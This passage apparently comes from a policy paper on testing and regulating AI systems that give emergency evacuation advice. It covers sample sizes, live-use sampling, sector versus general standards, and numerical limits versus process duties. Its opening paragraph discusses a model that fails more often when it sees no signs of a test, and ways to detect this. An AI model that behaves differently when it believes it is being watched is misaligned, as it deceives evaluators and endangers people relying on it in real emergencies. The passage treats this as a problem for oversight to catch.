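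Testers can look for the problem by running matched cases with and without obvious signs of a test. If the failure rate was 2% with the signs and 6% without them, they would need about 375 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can also replay real questions from past emergencies, with names and addresses removed. Neither method is conclusive, because the model may respond to signs that the testers haven't noticed.

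The best check is to sample the system's work in real use. If staff review 300 randomly chosen live replies and find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 100, whether the model treated the situation as a test or as real. Software outside the model adds protection that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. For example, a filter that blocks routes along closed roads works the same way in a test as in a real fire.

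### General rules and sector rules

The best argument for general rules is that many systems face the same problems. Every system that hands over decisions needs a trigger, a deadline and a default, whether it drives a taxi or answers phone calls. Shared rules let test laboratories reuse their methods and help buyers compare products. They also cover systems that fall between sectors, such as a county chatbot that answers questions about roads, shelters and asthma in one conversation.

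Sector rules can contain useful numbers. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A general standard therefore has to contain either a figure that is wrong for one of these uses or no figure.

They propose dividing the work between general standards, which would define the methods, records and types of test, and sector profiles, which would set the limits and operating conditions. In the clause above, the seven fields could come from a general standard, while emergency services would fill in the ten minutes and the 30 seconds. This arrangement is better, but it depends on somebody writing the sector profile. Bisconti and Galisai warn that each authority may assume the other is responsible. A general standard could guard against this by requiring deployers to set and publish their own limits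 until a profile exists.

### Numerical limits and process duties

Levy and Perl make the strongest case for numerical limits. Choosing an acceptable failure rate is a political decision, while testing for it is a technical one. If a public authority publishes the number, a company can't quietly make both decisions itself. Anyone can repeat the test and challenge the result without access to the model's internals. They acknowledge that the method depends on good sampling, and their proposed tools measure accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

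Requirements on how software is developed are most valuable for failures too rare to measure by testing. To show by testing alone that a flight control system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation rules therefore also control how developers write, review and trace their software. Khlaaf adds that hardware wears out at random, but software fails because of flaws in its design. A failure rate shows how often those flaws cause failures, but not where they are. Google's engineers similarly no longer consider a budget for acceptable errors good enough for losses that must never happen, such as a serious privacy breach.

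A company can meet a duty to hold an annual overload drill by running the drill and filing the report, even if the system fails. A process duty like this should therefore specify a consequence for failure, for example: "The operator shall hold an overload drill every six months, and shall not use the system in live response until it has passed the most recent one."

For evacuation advice, the county can set numerical limits for anything that happens often enough to measure, such as response times, wrong routes and unanswered questions. It needs process duties for rarer events, such as a false declaration during a real fire. The limits should also match the testing the county can afford. If it can pay for only 300 independent cases in each context, it should set the limit at 1 in 100, because it could not check a stricter one.
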